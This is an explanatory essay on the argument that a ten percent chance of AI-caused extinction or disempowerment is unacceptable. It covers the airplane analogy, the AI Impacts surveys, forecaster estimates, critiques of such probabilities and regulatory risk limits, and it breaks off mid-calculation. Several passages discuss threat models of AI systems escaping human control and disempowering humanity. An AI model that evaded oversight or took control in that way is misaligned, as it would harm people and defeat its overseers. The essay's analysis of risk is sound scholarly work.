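# The argument that a ten percent chance of AI catastrophe is unacceptable

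## What does the argument say, and where did it come from?

The moderate-probability argument is a case for caution about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). People who make it hold that even a chance of catastrophe of about ten percent is too high and warrants action, but they do not claim that AI will probably destroy humanity. The argument reached a wide public in March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT. People usually present it with a question about an airplane.

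The best-known version is *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, published in the *New York Times* on 24 March 2023 by the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the two founders of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit known for criticizing social media. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) asked readers to imagine boarding an airplane when half of its engineers warn of a 10 percent chance that it will crash and kill everyone on it, and then asked, "Would you still board?" They cited a 2022 survey of AI researchers, half of whom had put the chance of human extinction, or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, at 10 percent or more. They wrote that the companies behind large language models, the kind of system that runs ChatGPT, were "caught in a race to put all of humanity on that plane."

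Raskin used the same question on American television that month. The NBC anchor Lester Holt asked for his own view of the danger, and Raskin answered, "I don't know!" He then described the plane and its engineers, and Holt replied, "Leave me at the gate!" Raskin's argument didn't require his own estimate, because he relied on the testimony of people he assumed knew the technology better than he did.

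The comparison is about two weeks older than the op-ed. Harris and Raskin had already compared the survey result to a plane with a 10 percent chance "that everybody goes down" in *The Ai Dilemma*, a talk to technologists and decision-makers at a private gathering in San Francisco on 9 March 2023. The Center for Humane Technology (2023) later published the video as *The A.I. Dilemma*, and its page on the talk lists 3.6 million views. Harris and Raskin opened with extinction but told their audience that they were "not here to talk about AGI apocalypse" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as a person in all areas). They called that a real concern and went on to discuss cloned voices, scams and the careless release of language models.

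On 12 March, between the talk and the op-ed, the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein drew on the same survey without using the airplane analogy. In *This Changes Everything*, Klein (2023) asked whether you would work on a technology if you thought it had "a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity." He was asking about builders risking everyone's lives, whereas the airplane question is about passengers risking their own.

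### The vocabulary

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave a well-known reason for treating such events differently from other disasters. He compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He guessed that most people would see the larger moral gap between peace and the first war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was much larger. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books, writing about *The Precipice* by Parfit's student Toby Ord, explains that this is because the death of the last one percent would also end humanity's entire future.

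Loss of control is harder to define than extinction. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) finds the phrase "similarly bad outcomes" grimly funny and asks what could be as bad as the end of the species. One candidate is the "permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species," from a survey question that Klein quotes. People might go on living in such a world, and how bad it was would depend on how the AI systems in charge treated them. So Benthall's complaint has some force. A ten percent chance that everyone dies is a different risk from a ten percent chance of either that or something unspecified, and speakers seldom say which they mean.

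P(doom) is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The term began as insiders' shorthand, and its definition varies with the speaker. Shendruk (2026) uses doom to mean human extinction in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, a skeptical newsletter essay. Liron Shapira, who hosts a show of debates on AI risk, defines it more loosely in Doom Debates' *Eben Pagan (aka David DeAngelo) Interviews Liron* (2025), as the destruction of everything people have built as a species and a civilization. Time spans also vary. Shendruk quotes a researcher's estimate for "the next decade" and a few lines later restates it as an estimate for 2030.

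Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The essay *The Problem* defines it more strictly, as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Most people who state a p(doom) have future systems of roughly this kind in mind, and the 2022 survey asked about "future advanced A.I. systems." Harari and colleagues, however, addressed their demands to systems "with the power of GPT-4 and beyond," and OpenAI had released GPT-4 ten days earlier. They therefore applied a probability about future systems to a class that included an existing product. A defender can answer that systems like GPT-4 lead to superintelligence, but that is a further claim, which the airplane analogy does not support.

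### The argument in steps

Most versions fit the following reconstruction:

1. There is a chance of about ten percent that advanced AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Such a catastrophe would mean the death or permanent disempowerment of everyone.
3. In comparable cases, nobody accepts odds like these on an outcome like this.
4. Therefore the risk warrants action.

The argument depends on both the probability and the stakes. Mekelberg, in *AI should be about humans harnessing machines*, points out that a 10 percent chance of rain is a reason to leave the umbrella at home. Whether 10 percent seems small or large depends on the outcome. Objecting that a catastrophe has "only" a one-in-ten chance therefore doesn't rebut the argument, which doesn't depend on the chance being any higher.

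The airplane analogy supports premise 3. Nearly everyone who hears the question refuses to board, which shows that they already follow a rule against taking a one-in-ten chance of death for an ordinary trip. The analogy doesn't support premise 1, because the engineers' warning is part of the story and the listener has to accept the ten percent to answer. Harari and colleagues needed the survey to connect the number with AI, and whether a survey is strong enough evidence for that is a separate question. As for premise 2, the crash represents death, but nothing in the story represents disempowerment.

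The plane analogy also depends on assumptions about the choice. A passenger who stays at the gate is safe, loses little and can take another flight. If staying were dangerous too, refusing to board would no longer be the obvious answer, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom prefers to compare developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The passenger also decides for himself, whereas a few companies and governments make the decisions about AI, and most of the people at risk have no chance to refuse.

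Some of the argument's appeal may come from people's fear of flying. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz, in *AI could possibly end humanity*, that people think of airlines as dangerous compared with cars "when they're really not." This probably matters little at ten percent, since hardly anyone would get into a car at those odds either. A more serious weakness is that most people would also refuse a flight with a one percent chance of crashing, so the comparison shows at most that ten percent is above the threshold for unacceptable risk, not that ten percent is the threshold.

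Some people in the AI industry are an awkward exception to premise 3. Klein reports that he often asks people who develop AI why they continue if they think calamity is so possible. After a few pushes, many speak of a responsibility to usher the new form of intelligence into the world. They have heard the odds, and some have stated odds themselves, yet they go ahead. A defender of the argument can reply that the premise concerns the risks people accept for themselves, whereas these developers are accepting a risk on behalf of billions who were never asked. This is a good reply, but it turns an observation about how people behave into a moral claim about consent.

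Harari and colleagues also supported the argument with two comparisons that readers tend to forget. They wrote that drug companies cannot sell new medicines before rigorous safety checks, and that biotech laboratories cannot release new viruses to impress their shareholders. These comparisons do not depend on the ten percent figure, because such rules require the maker to show that a product is safe before anyone else has to show how dangerous it is.

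### Other versions of the comparison

The most common alternative to the airplane analogy is Russian roulette. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used it at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Russell said it was "a total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private firms "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth." His version emphasizes consent, because the person with the revolver is pointing it at others, and it gives the state a duty to step in. A flight takes its passengers somewhere they want to go, but a round of roulette has no purpose beyond the gamble, so anyone who accepts the analogy has already assumed that AI has no benefits. The odds also differ. One bullet in six chambers makes a risk of about 17 percent, and players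 take repeated turns, while a p(doom) of ten percent normally covers the whole development of the technology.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, caused public alarm by putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* compared his statement to Boeing's head of safety telling you before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company does not know how to make it safe. The warning now comes from a single official whose job is safety and whose employer profits from the product, which makes it harder to dismiss than an anonymous poll. The admission that the company has no solution is also new, and it matches what Hubinger wrote. CBS News, in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10%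 chance AI "could kill all humans"*, quoted him as saying that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence," alignment being the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend. But because the danger in this version lies in the next generation of aircraft, a passenger could consistently take today's flight and oppose the next model, a distinction that the 2023 version does not allow for.

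Eben Pagan, who interviewed Shapira for the Doom Debates episode, moved the warning to the airport. In his version, "all the mechanics and the people that built the plane" put the chance of a crash at 10 to 20 percent. Mechanics have inspected the particular aircraft at the gate, and they speak at the last moment when a passenger can turn back. Harari and colleagues had half of the engineers give the warning, so a listener could wonder about the other half. Pagan has all of them give it, which suggests a consensus that a survey median of ten percent does not imply, since about half of the respondents lie at or below the median.

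By November 2026 the question had spread widely. *Would You Board a Plane With a 10% Chance of Crashing?* (BrooklynDad_Defiant!, 2026), a political newsletter, has a flight attendant deliver the warning and adds a bottle of water with a 10 percent chance of containing poison. The story works as well as before, even though a flight attendant has no special knowledge of airframes. Once listeners accept the number, they respond to it and hardly at all to the credentials of the person who supplies it.

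### A small expected-value calculation

Advocates sometimes replace the picture with arithmetic. The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Suppose that only deaths count, that the whole ten percent is a chance of extinction, and that the world holds about 8.2 billion people. Then the calculation is:

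0.10 × 8.2 billion + 0.90 × 0 = 820 million expected deaths

In this example, either everyone dies or nobody does, and 820 million deaths is the average of those two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) uses the same reasoning to value a reduction in the risk. He explains that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because, if mathematicians can lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percent, they save over eight million expected lives. He must mean 0.1 percentage points, since 0.001 × 8.2 billion is 8.2 million. Cutting a ten percent risk by 0.1 percent of itself would save 820,000. His version of the calculation is more useful for decisions because it values something a person can do. A policy that lowered the risk from ten percent to nine would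 save 82 million expected lives, while a costly policy that left the risk unchanged would save none.

The figure of 820 million is not enough to decide what to do, because the calculation covers only one of the options a decision-maker would have to compare. It also assigns zero to every future without a catastrophe, which ignores the cures AI could bring and the lives that could be lost to a delay. Nor does it include the future generations that Parfit cared about. Benthall writes risk as R = H × E × V, the probability of a hazard times the value of what is exposed to it times its vulnerability. He notes that the exposure could include, at most, every human life until the sun burns out, which would make 820 million far too low. As a count of deaths, though, the figure is too high if part of the ten percent is disempowerment that leaves survivors.

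### Two conclusions

"The risk warrants action" can mean that a ten percent risk warrants serious attention, spending and safeguards, or, more strongly, that continuing to build the technology is unacceptable until the risk has fallen. The natural answer to the airplane question is a flat refusal, which matches the stronger conclusion, but many people who cite the number ask for much less.

Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI catastrophe within a decade "seems not an unreasonable estimate." International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes his conclusion that "We should obviously be cautious." Mekelberg thinks the odds justify "stopping and assessing the risks," which is more a call for reflection than for shutting down the industry. Russell goes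 further, telling a World Economic Forum podcast that companies should not be building AGI "unless they already have a solution" for keeping control of it.

Some speakers move between the weaker and stronger conclusions. Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's founders, supported the weaker one in 2023 when he signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He has also described the current path as "playing Russian roulette with humanity," and in March 2026, according to International Business Times, he told Canada's House of Commons that it is "not acceptable to deploy dangerous models" that could evade human control. This comes close to the stronger conclusion, though a ban on deployment would still let a company build such a model and keep it in the laboratory. One contributor to a collection by Imagining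 the Digital Future (2026) goes from calling extinction "an overriding priority" to calling for an international ban on more powerful systems within two sentences. However, that author thinks extinction or complete disempowerment is more likely than not, which is a reason for the ban that someone who puts the chance at ten percent doesn't have.

The op-ed can be read as a call for safeguards or for a stop. Harari and colleagues asked for "whatever speed enables us to get this right" and called on world leaders to "buy time." That means safeguards if getting it right takes six months of testing, but a stop if nobody yet knows how to do it. Klein ended his column with a choice between faster adaptation to AI and an enforceable decision to slow its development, and added that both together might not be enough. Later, on the podcast of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, he said he would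 slow AI down by "forcing it to be better," with standards that a product must meet before release. Although such standards sound like safeguards, his example was a demand that developers be able to explain how their systems work, at a level that he said would render the major systems of the day "null and void."

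## Where does the ten percent come from, and can it carry the argument?

The figure that Harari and colleagues quoted comes from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the group contacted about 4,271 people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, for a response rate of 17 percent.

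Most of those 738 people never saw a question about extinction, because AI Impacts kept the survey short by giving many questions only to random subsets of respondents. One subset estimated the chance that future advances in AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the species, and the median of their 149 answers was 5 percent. Another subset estimated the chance that the same outcome will result from human inability to control advanced AI, and the median of their 162 answers was 10 percent. The claim that half of the researchers gave 10 percent or more is therefore based on the loss-of-control question, for which half of the respondents is 81 people.

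The loss-of-control result is also puzzling. Its median was twice as high as the median for extinction from AI by any route, even though losing control is only one of those routes. Katja Grace, who led the survey, called this weird in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). She pointed out that different people had answered the two questions and that opinion seemed to lie close to the divide between 5 and 10 percent. If most people answer in round numbers, a small difference between the two groups is enough to double the median. AI Impacts also suggested another explanation, the known bias of finding a specific story more probable than the general statement that includes it.

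A broader question asked all respondents to divide 100 percent among five long-run effects of advanced AI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst category was 5 percent and the mean was 14 percent. Forty-eight percent of respondents gave it at least 10 percent, and a quarter gave it zero. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports 559 answers to this question. Harari and colleagues could therefore have written "nearly half" and relied on a much larger group.

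AI Impacts chose the 162 people at random from its respondents, so the share giving at least 10 percent is uncertain by about eight percentage points either way. That margin is wide, but it wouldn't turn half of the researchers into a tiny minority. The small number of answers is therefore a less serious problem than the possibility that the 738 people who replied differ from the 3,500 or so who did not.

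### The later surveys

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 with authors from six publication venues instead of two, and 2,778 researchers took part. The new survey also included a version of the extinction question limited to the next 100 years. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian business article, reports that the group sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

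| Year of answers | Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Future AI advances | 149 | 5% |
| 2022 | Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% |
| 2023 | Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% |
| 2023 | Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% |
| 2024 | All three versions together | 1,489 | 10% |

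In 2023, between 41 and 51 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more, depending on which extinction question they received. On the five-outcome question, the share was 38 percent, down from 48 percent the year before. In 2024, the median answer to the general question about AI advances rose from 5 to 10 percent, and the mean was 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent. The sentence in the op-ed therefore fits the 2024 answers better than the answers the op-ed cited.

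These results don't mean that researchers in general want AI development to stop. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 34 percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace had risen from 5 to 9 percent. If half of the researchers in 2024 put the risk at 10 percent or more and only a third preferred a slower pace, then many accepted the number without concluding that development should slow. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the respondents to a later survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the difference in their results doesn't show that researchers changed their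 minds.

### Are these the engineers who built the plane?

Harari and colleagues described a warning from half the engineers who built the plane. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at academic venues, a much wider group than the staff of the companies that build the largest models. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks its latest sample probably underrepresents researchers at those companies, because the companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

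The respondents also lack the kind of knowledge that makes an aircraft engineer's warning so alarming, which comes from stress tests and a long record of crashes. Grace and colleagues write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and that experts on a subject often forecast it badly. Only about 10 percent of the respondents in 2023 said they had thought a great deal about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Aircraft engineers who saw a one-in-ten chance of a crash would probably not blame passengers' fear mostly on ignorance, but 55 percent of those asked in the same survey thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due "to a large extent" or "almost entirely" to misunderstandings of AI research.

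By 2026, people who do build these systems were giving estimates too. Besides Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent within a decade, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists an estimate of about 50 percent from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who gave no time span in the statement it cites. It also lists a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article in the Czech technology publication SMARTmania, adds that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance at no less than 10 percent, a figure he finds absurdly high.

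These people are closer to the engineers in the story, but they aren't a random sample. Palisade Research, the nonprofit that interviewed Irving and Nanda, admits that it found its interview subjects through its own contacts and that safety teams are overrepresented among them. The broad surveys include many people who don't build the most advanced systems, and the statements from inside the companies come mostly from people with a reason to speak out.

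The estimates also cover different time spans, which makes them harder still to compare. The general AI Impacts question sets no time limit. Hubinger spoke of the next decade, but a summary in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which leaves about four years. If the risk were the same every year, a 10 percent risk over a century would be about 0.1 percent a year, over ten years about 1 percent, and over four years about 2.6 percent. The last annual risk is about twenty-five times the first, which a reader who hears only "ten percent" may not notice.

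### Complaints about the surveys, and the reply

The most common complaint is non-response bias. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future, which would push the results up. Another complaint is about wording: Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts phrased the extinction question in 2023. The article also described a wider worry that attention to speculative futures distracts society from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and privacy violations. It connected this attention to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its resources and has increasingly focused on AI as an existential threat.

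Replying in AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, Grace explains that the invitation to the 2023 survey described its subject only as "the future of AI progress" and that the group paid respondents $50 to attract people with no special interest in risk. On average, 96 percent of the people who saw a question answered it. Half of the respondents considered everyday harms such as misinformation before they saw any mention of extinction. Some of the bias may even lower the results, since researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond but gave higher extinction estimates when they did.

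Grace's best evidence is that the median for extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5 percent among respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Such people are unlikely to have taken the survey out of alarm about AI. She also tested the effect of dropouts. Since 95 percent of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, the median would still be 5 percent even if every dropout had been among the least worried.

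That is a good defense of the 2023 survey, but it doesn't fully cover the survey behind the op-ed. Grace and colleagues report that only 73 percent of respondents finished the 2022 survey. If everyone who left had been less worried than everyone who stayed, the true median would be at about the 31st percentile of the answers received, which could be well below 10 percent. This is an extreme assumption, and the similar results of 2023 make it implausible. Still, Grace was defending a median of 5 percent, and she treats even that as a rough estimate that needs more analysis. She doesn't claim to have shown that the typical researcher puts the risk at 10 percent.

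She also concedes that AI Impacts can't tell how much of the estimated risk is extinction. Some respondents wrote in other disasters, and researchers often seem to worry more about outcomes in which people survive.

### Lower estimates from forecasters

The most elaborate attempt to estimate the risk by other means is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. For months, experts on AI and other threats discussed their estimates with superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, and the organizers paid participants for persuading one another. The median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 percent among the AI experts and 0.38 percent among the superforecasters. Grace and colleagues also give a median of 4.75 percent for a small group of specialists in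 existential risk.

The tournament figures differ from the AI Impacts results partly because they cover only extinction by 2100, while the AI Impacts question includes disempowerment and usually has no end date. A person could consistently give 3 percent to one and 10 percent to the other. The difference in questions doesn't explain the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters, who differed by a factor of eight on the same question. The AI experts also disagreed widely among themselves. A quarter of them gave 12 percent or more and a quarter gave 0.25 percent or less, so ten percent was within the range of expert opinion but toward its upper end.

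The phrasing of the question had an even larger effect on the public. When the organizers gave college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the estimates of extinction risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. AI Impacts doubts that its own respondents made a similar mistake, because someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to give a whole percentage would write 0 or 1 and would be unlikely to write 5. That reasoning is plausible for researchers who work with numbers, but nobody has tested them with the same examples.

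The tournament also dates from 2022, and AI has advanced a great deal since then. The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys experts, forecasters and the public, and in spring 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of the world's population. A Bloomberg column, published in Greek by Insider.gr, called these surveys the best attempt its writer knew of to estimate the risk. The column concluded that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worryingly high.

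Estimates are considerably higher for catastrophes less severe than extinction. In the 2022 tournament, the estimate for a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity was 2.1 percent, more than five times the superforecasters' figure for extinction. When the threshold is lower still, ten percent is an ordinary estimate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts judged 18 of 24 risks from AI to have more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. Its examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or a financial loss of $100 billion. Humanity would survive these terrible events, so the study doesn't support the argument's first premise.

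### The case against using the numbers at all

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think governments should ignore all of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a probability estimate should carry no weight without evidence. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, nobody would act before asking for the evidence. Individuals can choose whether to act on such an estimate, but a government that restricts people's freedom has to justify doing so publicly. They say a liberal state should not impose such restrictions on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would hurt the people and companies that benefit from open models.

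Narayanan and Kapoor look for a way to justify an estimate of extinction risk from AI to a skeptic. One way is to count past cases. An insurer, for example, estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, whom statisticians call a reference class. No such class exists for extinction caused by AI. Forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

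A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases. They can also use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and destroy agriculture. There is no comparable theory for AI, where the uncertainty is about future inventions and how people will govern them. On this view, forecasters have only their own judgment to rely on. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that the tournament's participants gave and found much the same speculation that other people offer about superintelligent AI.

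Narayanan and Kapoor give two reasons to doubt a forecaster's estimate of AI catastrophe even when the forecaster has a good record. Skill at predicting elections may not carry over to an event so different from an election, and a good record can hide a habit of overstating small risks. They illustrate the second point with two imaginary forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event they are asked about. F always reports it, and G does too, except that G never goes below 1 percent. G therefore gives a one-in-a-million event a probability ten thousand times too high.

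How long would it take to discover that F is better? Suppose the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. The two differ on only a fraction ε of events, and even there by a small amount. With the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy, F's average advantage is on the order of ε². Random variation in the average score shrinks only with the square root of N, the number of forecasts, so the number needed is roughly:

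N ≈ 1/ε⁴ = 1/(0.01)⁴ = 100 million

With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, the number of predictions required is about 1/ε⁶, or a trillion when ε is 0.01, which is more than any forecaster will ever make. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so an uncertain forecaster has a reason to give a higher probability.

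The thought experiment weakens the case for 1 percent over one in a million more than it weakens the case for 10 percent. For a forecaster who never went below 10 percent, ε would be 0.1, and the same formulas give about ten thousand forecasts for the logarithmic score and a million for the Brier score. Those are still large numbers, but a forecaster who gave every remote danger a one-in-ten chance would be much easier to detect. The lack of a reference class is a problem for both estimates, because a forecaster could be accurate about everything else and wrong about AI.

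Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to expect the estimates to be too high. People who believe AI can transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Averaging many estimates doesn't remove a bias that the forecasters share. Later forecasters can also anchor on published medians, so that agreement grows without new evidence.

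*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the general AI Impacts question. The median was 10.0 percent, and the middle 90 percent of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower spread than among human experts. These are not 241 independent opinions, because language models learn from human writing, and by 2026 many people had repeated the ten percent figure in writing.

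### Does uncertainty favor caution or inaction?

The obvious reply is that a lack of good estimates is not evidence of safety. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could claim that restrictions on AI development are "likely to increase x-risk" if nobody can estimate the risk. The same reader agreed that policies should help even if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to help if the risk is high as well.

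Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of the risk, yet they make a confident judgment about which policies would raise it. Calling a risk "negligible" is also an estimate, and different readers will take the word to mean anything from one in a hundred to one in a billion. A number at least lets two people discover that they disagree and say in advance what evidence would change their minds. AI Impacts makes the related point that a government that decides to speed up or regulate a technology relies on a guess about benefits and harms, even if it refuses to write the guess down.

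Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict freedom, so an unsupported high estimate needs more scrutiny than an unsupported low one. Supporters of the moderate-probability argument would place the burden on AI companies, as Harari and colleagues did when they compared AI to new medicines. No survey can settle this dispute, because it is about who must justify their position when there isn't enough evidence.

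Another reader raised a problem that neither side has solved. An estimate of the danger from an asteroid can leave out human action, since the asteroid is coming anyway. With AI, people both create the danger and reduce it, and companies work on making their systems controllable partly because customers want products that follow instructions. A person who says "ten percent" might mean the risk if everyone carries on as now, or the risk after all the safety work and regulation that person expects. Only the first properly estimates what precaution could prevent. Williams's figure of 70 percent at least has a stated condition, whereas the AI Impacts question leaves respondents to choose their own.

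Carissa Véliz, a University of Oxford philosopher who wrote a book on prediction and power, is more skeptical. She told The Irish Times in September 2026 that predictions are guesses and that people's desires influence them. In her book she writes that estimates of AI risk are "all over the place because we are clueless". She fears that alarming forecasts make the world more dangerous, since frightened people may freeze or give more power to those who promise safety. Yet she too thinks some guesses are better than others, and considers the superforecasters "probably closer to an accurate prediction".

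If Véliz is right about that, the ten percent estimate is probably much too high. But the other side could still be right, and a person who isn't sure whom to believe can give some weight to both.

### Averaging over the disagreement

Suppose someone gives 80 percent weight to the superforecasters' 0.38 percent and 20 percent weight to a worried group that puts the risk at 25 percent. About a quarter of the AI Impacts respondents in 2024 gave at least that much, so the higher figure isn't a fringe view. The average is:

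0.80 × 0.38% + 0.20 × 25% = 0.304% + 5% ≈ 5.3%

Almost all of the result comes from the worried group, even though this person thinks the superforecasters are four times more likely to be right. Being fairly sure that the superforecasters are right therefore doesn't justify acting as if their number were correct. The average falls below 1 percent only if the worried group gets a weight of less than about 2.5 percent. Reaching 10 percent requires giving that group a weight of about 39 percent, which is a lot of trust to place in it.

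A critic such as Narayanan or Kapoor would reject the weights. Neither group has a record of predicting extinctions, so the 80 and the 20 are guesses about which group to trust. The two groups' estimates may also describe different events, since the 0.38 percent is for extinction by 2100 and the AI Impacts figures include disempowerment at any time. The result also depends on the averaging method. The calculation above suits someone who thinks one group is right but doesn't know which. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds, on the assumption that each group is partly right, and gives only about 0.9 percent with the same weights.

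The example shows how confident a skeptic must be to dismiss the danger, but it can't establish that the risk is 5.3 percent. It also shows that the same disagreement can yield a figure well below ten percent. Someone who defends the argument with an average like this one has to be willing to say that 5 percent, or perhaps 1 percent, is also too high, although at much smaller probabilities the reasoning begins to look like Pascal's wager.

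## How much risk of disaster do societies accept elsewhere?

The argument's third premise is that nobody accepts odds like these in comparable cases. Axios claimed in an article on the extinction debate that almost nobody would tolerate a ten percent risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. Regulators publish risk limits for several dangerous technologies, so anyone can check the claim and calculate how far ten percent exceeds those limits.

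### Airliners and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration decides whether a new airliner's design is safe enough. Its guide for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets stricter limits on failures that do more harm. A failure that significantly reduces safety margins may occur about once in 100,000 flight hours, and one that seriously injures or kills a few people about once in 10 million. A catastrophic failure, which kills several people and usually destroys the airplane, must have a probability on the order of one in a billion or less per flight hour. Designers must also ensure that no single part's failure can cause a crash, however reliable the part is.

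The figure of one in a billion applies separately to each way an airplane can fail. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, faults in aircraft systems had caused about four accidents per 10 million flight hours, and the new objective was less than one. Assuming that a typical large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each may contribute only a hundredth of that limit, or one in a billion per hour. The comparison with AI should use the total, one in 10 million per hour. A 10 percent chance of crashing on a five-hour flight is about 2 percent an hour, or roughly 200,000 times that objective.

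Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day. If one flight in ten crashed, the daily total would be:

0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000 crashes

Axios is clearly right about planes. With about 125 people on each airplane, 10,000 crashes in a day would kill 1.25 million people. The world's airlines have only about 30,000 aircraft, so they would lose a third on the first day and have hardly any left by the end of the week.

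The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one in 10,000 per reactor per year for severe core damage. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has a limit of one in 100,000 a year, and an objective of one in 10 million, for accidents at a single site that would kill 100 people or more. No regulator would license a reactor with a ten percent chance of melting down. But the world has about 440 reactors, and if each only just met the American benchmark, the chance of severe core damage somewhere within ten years would be about 36 percent. Societies therefore live with odds above one in ten of a serious nuclear accident, which they can do because it would leave most of the world unharmed. That is not true of an existential catastrophe.

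### The British limit, and a conversion of units

Britain's Health and Safety Executive, which regulates safety at work, explains how it decides whether a risk is acceptable in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The agency divides risks into three regions. It regards a yearly risk of death below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Above an upper limit, it regards a risk as unacceptable whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep the activity. Between these limits, people may tolerate a risk for the sake of its benefits, but only if whoever creates it has made it as low as reasonably practicable. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that this typically means reducing the risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

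The upper limit is one in 1,000 a year for workers and one in 10,000 a year for people outside the workplace whom others expose to a danger "in the wider interest of society." HSE had suggested both figures in a document on nuclear power stations, which it first published in 1988 on the recommendation of Sir Frank Layfield.

The ten percent figure needs converting before anyone can compare it with a yearly limit. Evan Hubinger's estimate was more than 10 percent within a decade. If the risk is the same every year, and p is the yearly risk, then the chance of surviving all ten years is (1 − p)¹⁰, which must equal 0.90. So:

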